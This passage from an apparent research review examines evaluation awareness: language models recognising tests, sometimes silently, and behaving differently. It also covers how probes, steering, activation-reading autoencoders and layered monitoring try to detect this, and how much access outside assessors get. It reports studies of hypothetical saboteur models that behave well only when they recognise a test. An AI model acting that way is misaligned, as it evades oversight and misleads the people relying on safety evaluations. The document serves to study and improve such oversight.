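A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the model sometimes recognises the test. Suppose a saboteur recognises the test described above 60% of the time and then always behaves well. The test now misses 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62% of saboteurs instead of 5%. A clean result lowers the probability of sabotage from 2% to only 1.3%, and repeating the test hardly helps if the model recognises every version by the same cues.

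*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

Counting such remarks may also miss many cases in which a model recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving, and found that most of them almost never mentioned being tested. A model that says nothing may not have noticed the test, or may have noticed without saying so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied the second possibility in models trained to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. When the models' reasoning no longer detectably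 mentioned testing, the difference in style remained, at 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because these models were deliberately trained to change style, the experiment shows that silent test recognition can affect behaviour, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

### Probes and steering in open models

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of being tested in Llama 3.3 70B. Their preferred probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC of 0.816. A random control scored 0.517, and simple classifiers based on prompt length and special characters scored 0.584 and 0.598. The probe's score is slightly inflated because they also used the same data to choose the best of 80 layers.

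They then ran the probe on prompts from four sets of deception tests. It classified as test-like 100% of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of the role-play prompts, and 37% of those in which the model might lie to a user. If the probe's labels are right, the model represented most of these scenarios as artificial. But the probe also flagged real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems, and the prompts it classified as tests often had more structured formatting. It may therefore detect text that looks like a benchmark, whether or not the model represents that text as a test.

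The steering results are also weak. The researchers told the model to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but a feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so the effect was not specific to awareness. Adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%, far more than any of the steering directions, although the sentence may have worked simply by countering the instruction to do badly.

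*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tested the six other open models whose probes, as described earlier, outperformed random directions. The researchers built each probe from only 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They then compared the probe's readings with the models' written responses to 1,000 test prompts. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the readings and the written signs never exceeded 0.19. In four of the six models, this correlation was no higher than for random directions.

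Steering the activations towards "evaluation" made models mention testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The strongest edits were as large as a typical activation, and large edits sometimes produced empty responses. This does not establish that ordinary variation along the same direction, without steering, changes how a model behaves in a test. In one model, Nemotron3 49B, the probe at the last token worked well only in the earliest layers, which suggests that it responded to a surface feature of the text.

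### Reading Claude's activations in words

Anthropic has applied a newer method to its own models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards a small reconstruction error,

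‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Nothing in this objective requires a description to be true, and some contain false details. For example, given text about a historical dynasty, the system might name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means.

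One such check helped researchers fix a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to malformed training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. Even unreliable descriptions were good enough for this purpose, because a false lead would have wasted little more than the time needed to search the data.

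Using the method to assess a model's honesty or safety needs stronger evidence. In the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a scenario for a test without saying so. The model's real beliefs are unobservable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check whether the descriptions varied as expected. Signs of test awareness appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, gives a rate of 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate below 1% for real conversations.

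The gap between 26% and 1% is less informative than it looks, because coding problems differ from ordinary conversations in subject and format as well as in being tests. The rewritten scenarios are a better comparison, although a detector of artificial-looking text would respond to the rewriting just as a detector of tests would.

Newer models may make internal readings more necessary. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, citing the model's system card (the safety document published with it). OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings concern what the models write, so they don't show that any internal reading is accurate.

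The four grades in the GRADE system give a compact way to compare the claims about evaluation awareness:

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts and ordinary requests produce different activations in open models | high | Probes beat random directions in seven models |
| That difference represents "this is a test" | low | Format and subject could explain much of it |
| Open models use it to decide how to behave in tests | very low | Steering mostly changed what they said about testing |
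| Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes takes a scenario for a test without saying so | moderate | The readings fell when scenarios became more realistic, but nobody can check them directly |
| A model can act on test recognition without mentioning it | high | Models trained to do so kept the behaviour when they stopped mentioning tests |

Low-grade evidence is enough to justify making a test more realistic, because an unnecessary rewrite does little harm, but not to justify discarding the runs that a probe flags and trusting the rest. In the sabotage example, a probe that caught 70% of the recognised runs and raised no false alarms would still leave 18 recognised runs for every 40 unrecognised ones. A clean result in one of the remaining runs would lower the probability of sabotage only to about 0.7%, which is seven times the developer's limit.

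### How developers and assessors use internal evidence

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey. Its work includes monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not mention and tracing the causes of incidents. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers and a human response. Many false alarms are acceptable in a first layer if later layers can check them easily, but the cases it misses may never reach those layers.

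Outside assessors have mostly worked with behaviour, written reasoning and company documents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR had access to the participating developers' most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning and non-public information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also of METR, later reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, relying only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report on a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents and found neither "activation" nor "interpretability" in it.

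In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. The model may recognise the tests, it may already have caused harm inside the company, and the risk also depends on the company's own safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms:

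| Assessor | Question | Access described | Analysis of internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models work covertly against their developers without detection? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | not specified |
| Goodfire | What is going wrong during training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform | yes |
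| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Outputs from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | not specified |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | not specified |

An assessor who can only request outputs from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from one stage of training, can run behavioural tests on it but cannot train a probe or patch activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating on the task. But OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The assessor with the clearest access to internal evidence is therefore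 not the one best placed to give the public an independent verdict.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) also calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. During its six weeks at the company, Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research describes a similar right to explain the limits of its four-month assessment.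 These disclosures let readers tell whether a test found nothing or the assessor could not run it.

### A template for the decision-maker

A report to a decision-maker should grade the evidence separately from the recommendation, as GRADE does. The example below uses Nguyen and colleagues' results, but the decision, costs and recommendation are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Should we count good behaviour in the insider-trading scenarios as evidence that Llama 3.3 70B is safe? |
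| **Claim** | The model's activations on these prompts resemble its activations on known tests. |
| **Evidence** | A linear probe at layer 23 classified 100% of the prompts as test-like. Its AUC on a separate set of test and deployment prompts was 0.816, against 0.598 for the best simple cue. |
| **Grade for each question** | Behaviour: not tested. Information: moderate. Use: very low, since steering had almost no effect. Label: low. Mechanism: not tested. |
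| **Remaining explanations** | The probe may respond to formatting or to benchmark-like subjects. |
| **Cost of a mistake** | If we distrust the scenarios needlessly, we lose a week rewriting them. If we trust them wrongly, we may release a model that misbehaves in use. |
| **Access and limits** | We had the weights and all activations. We tested one model and chose the layer on the same data as the reported AUC. |
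| **Recommendation** | Do not count the good behaviour towards release yet. Rewrite the scenarios to resemble real requests and run them again. |
| **What would change it** | Similar behaviour on the rewritten scenarios, with a probe that still works when tests and real requests share the same format. |
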